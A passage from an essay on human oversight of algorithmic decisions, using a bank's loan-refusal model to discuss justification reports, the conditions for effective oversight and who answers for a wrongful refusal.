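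In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its plan. It must show that the use should not be banned outright, and consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If staff are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency must provide evidence that they can. Green suggests testing this first with lay people, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the job. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring the results, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

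In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report and can reject the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Green wrote about governments, and a private bank has no city council to approve its plans. A financial regulator could review the report instead, though it would need staff who could judge the evidence. The bank would have to state plainly what it expects its officers to do. If predicting default requires little individual judgement and the model is reliable, Green's scheme would let the model largely determine the decision. He warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. The bank should then tell applicants that the decision is largely automated, and should not present the officer as the decision-maker.

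The proposal's main drawback is delay. While an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval, staff keep making decisions the old way, which may be less accurate or more biased than using the algorithm. Laboratory tests may also fail to predict how people will behave at work, so the later monitoring matters.

### Who answers for the whole decision

Dividing the duty could make it easier for everyone to avoid blame. Suppose the provider discloses in its manual that it tested the model on few people like the applicant who has just returned from ten years abroad. The bank's lawyers read the manual but do not pass the warning on to branches. The officer checks every fact in the file, finds no mistakes and refuses the loan. Each can truthfully say that they explained their own part, but nobody noticed that the label was unreliable for this applicant.

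Sterz and colleagues offer a way to decide who could reasonably have prevented this. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | They can change the system's operation or its effects | Met only if they can stop a refusal or refer it to someone who can |
| Epistemic access | They know enough about the situation, the risks and what they can do about them | Met if they know what the label means, how often it is wrong and when it is unreliable |
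| Self-control | They can choose a course of action, carry it out and keep their attention on the task | Doubtful if the work is rushed or very dull |
| Fitting intentions | They want to reduce the risk | Doubtful if their pay depends on speed |

An officer could meet the second condition without understanding how the model calculates a label, because the condition does not require perfect knowledge. The fourth depends partly on how the bank designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though it cannot guarantee them.

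Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions together sufficient for moral responsibility. An officer would therefore share responsibility for the refusal if they knew the label was unreliable for people returning from abroad and could have referred the case but did not bother. An officer who never received the warning would not share that responsibility. Similarly, Green would not exempt staff from accountability, but he thinks leaders should not blame them for failing at a task nobody should have expected them to do.

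People's own sense of responsibility may follow the same pattern. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash when they had no meaningful choice. Bank officers may likewise stop feeling responsible for refusals if the bank forbids them to question labels.

The bank is best placed to answer for the whole decision because it chose the model, set the policy and decided how much time officers have. It can also demand information from the provider in a contract, which an applicant cannot do. The GDPR, Article 86 and US lending law already place the duty to the applicant on an organisation, so others can share the work of explaining while the organisation keeps that duty. If the provider withheld a warning, the bank can pursue the provider, but the applicant should not have to work out which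 of them was at fault.

Someone at the bank still has to coordinate the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, recommends defining each overseer's concrete tasks and whether they work alone, in a team or across organisations. The senior risk analyst named in the second letter could be responsible for checking that the three paragraphs fit together and for reversing the decision if they do not. The officer would remain responsible for the last paragraph, and a manager could fairly discipline an officer who claimed to have checked the bank statements but had not.

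A small lender may have no such analyst. It could pay the provider to investigate disputed labels, but someone at the lender would still need the authority to reject the provider's answer. If it can arrange neither, it should not use the model to refuse loans.
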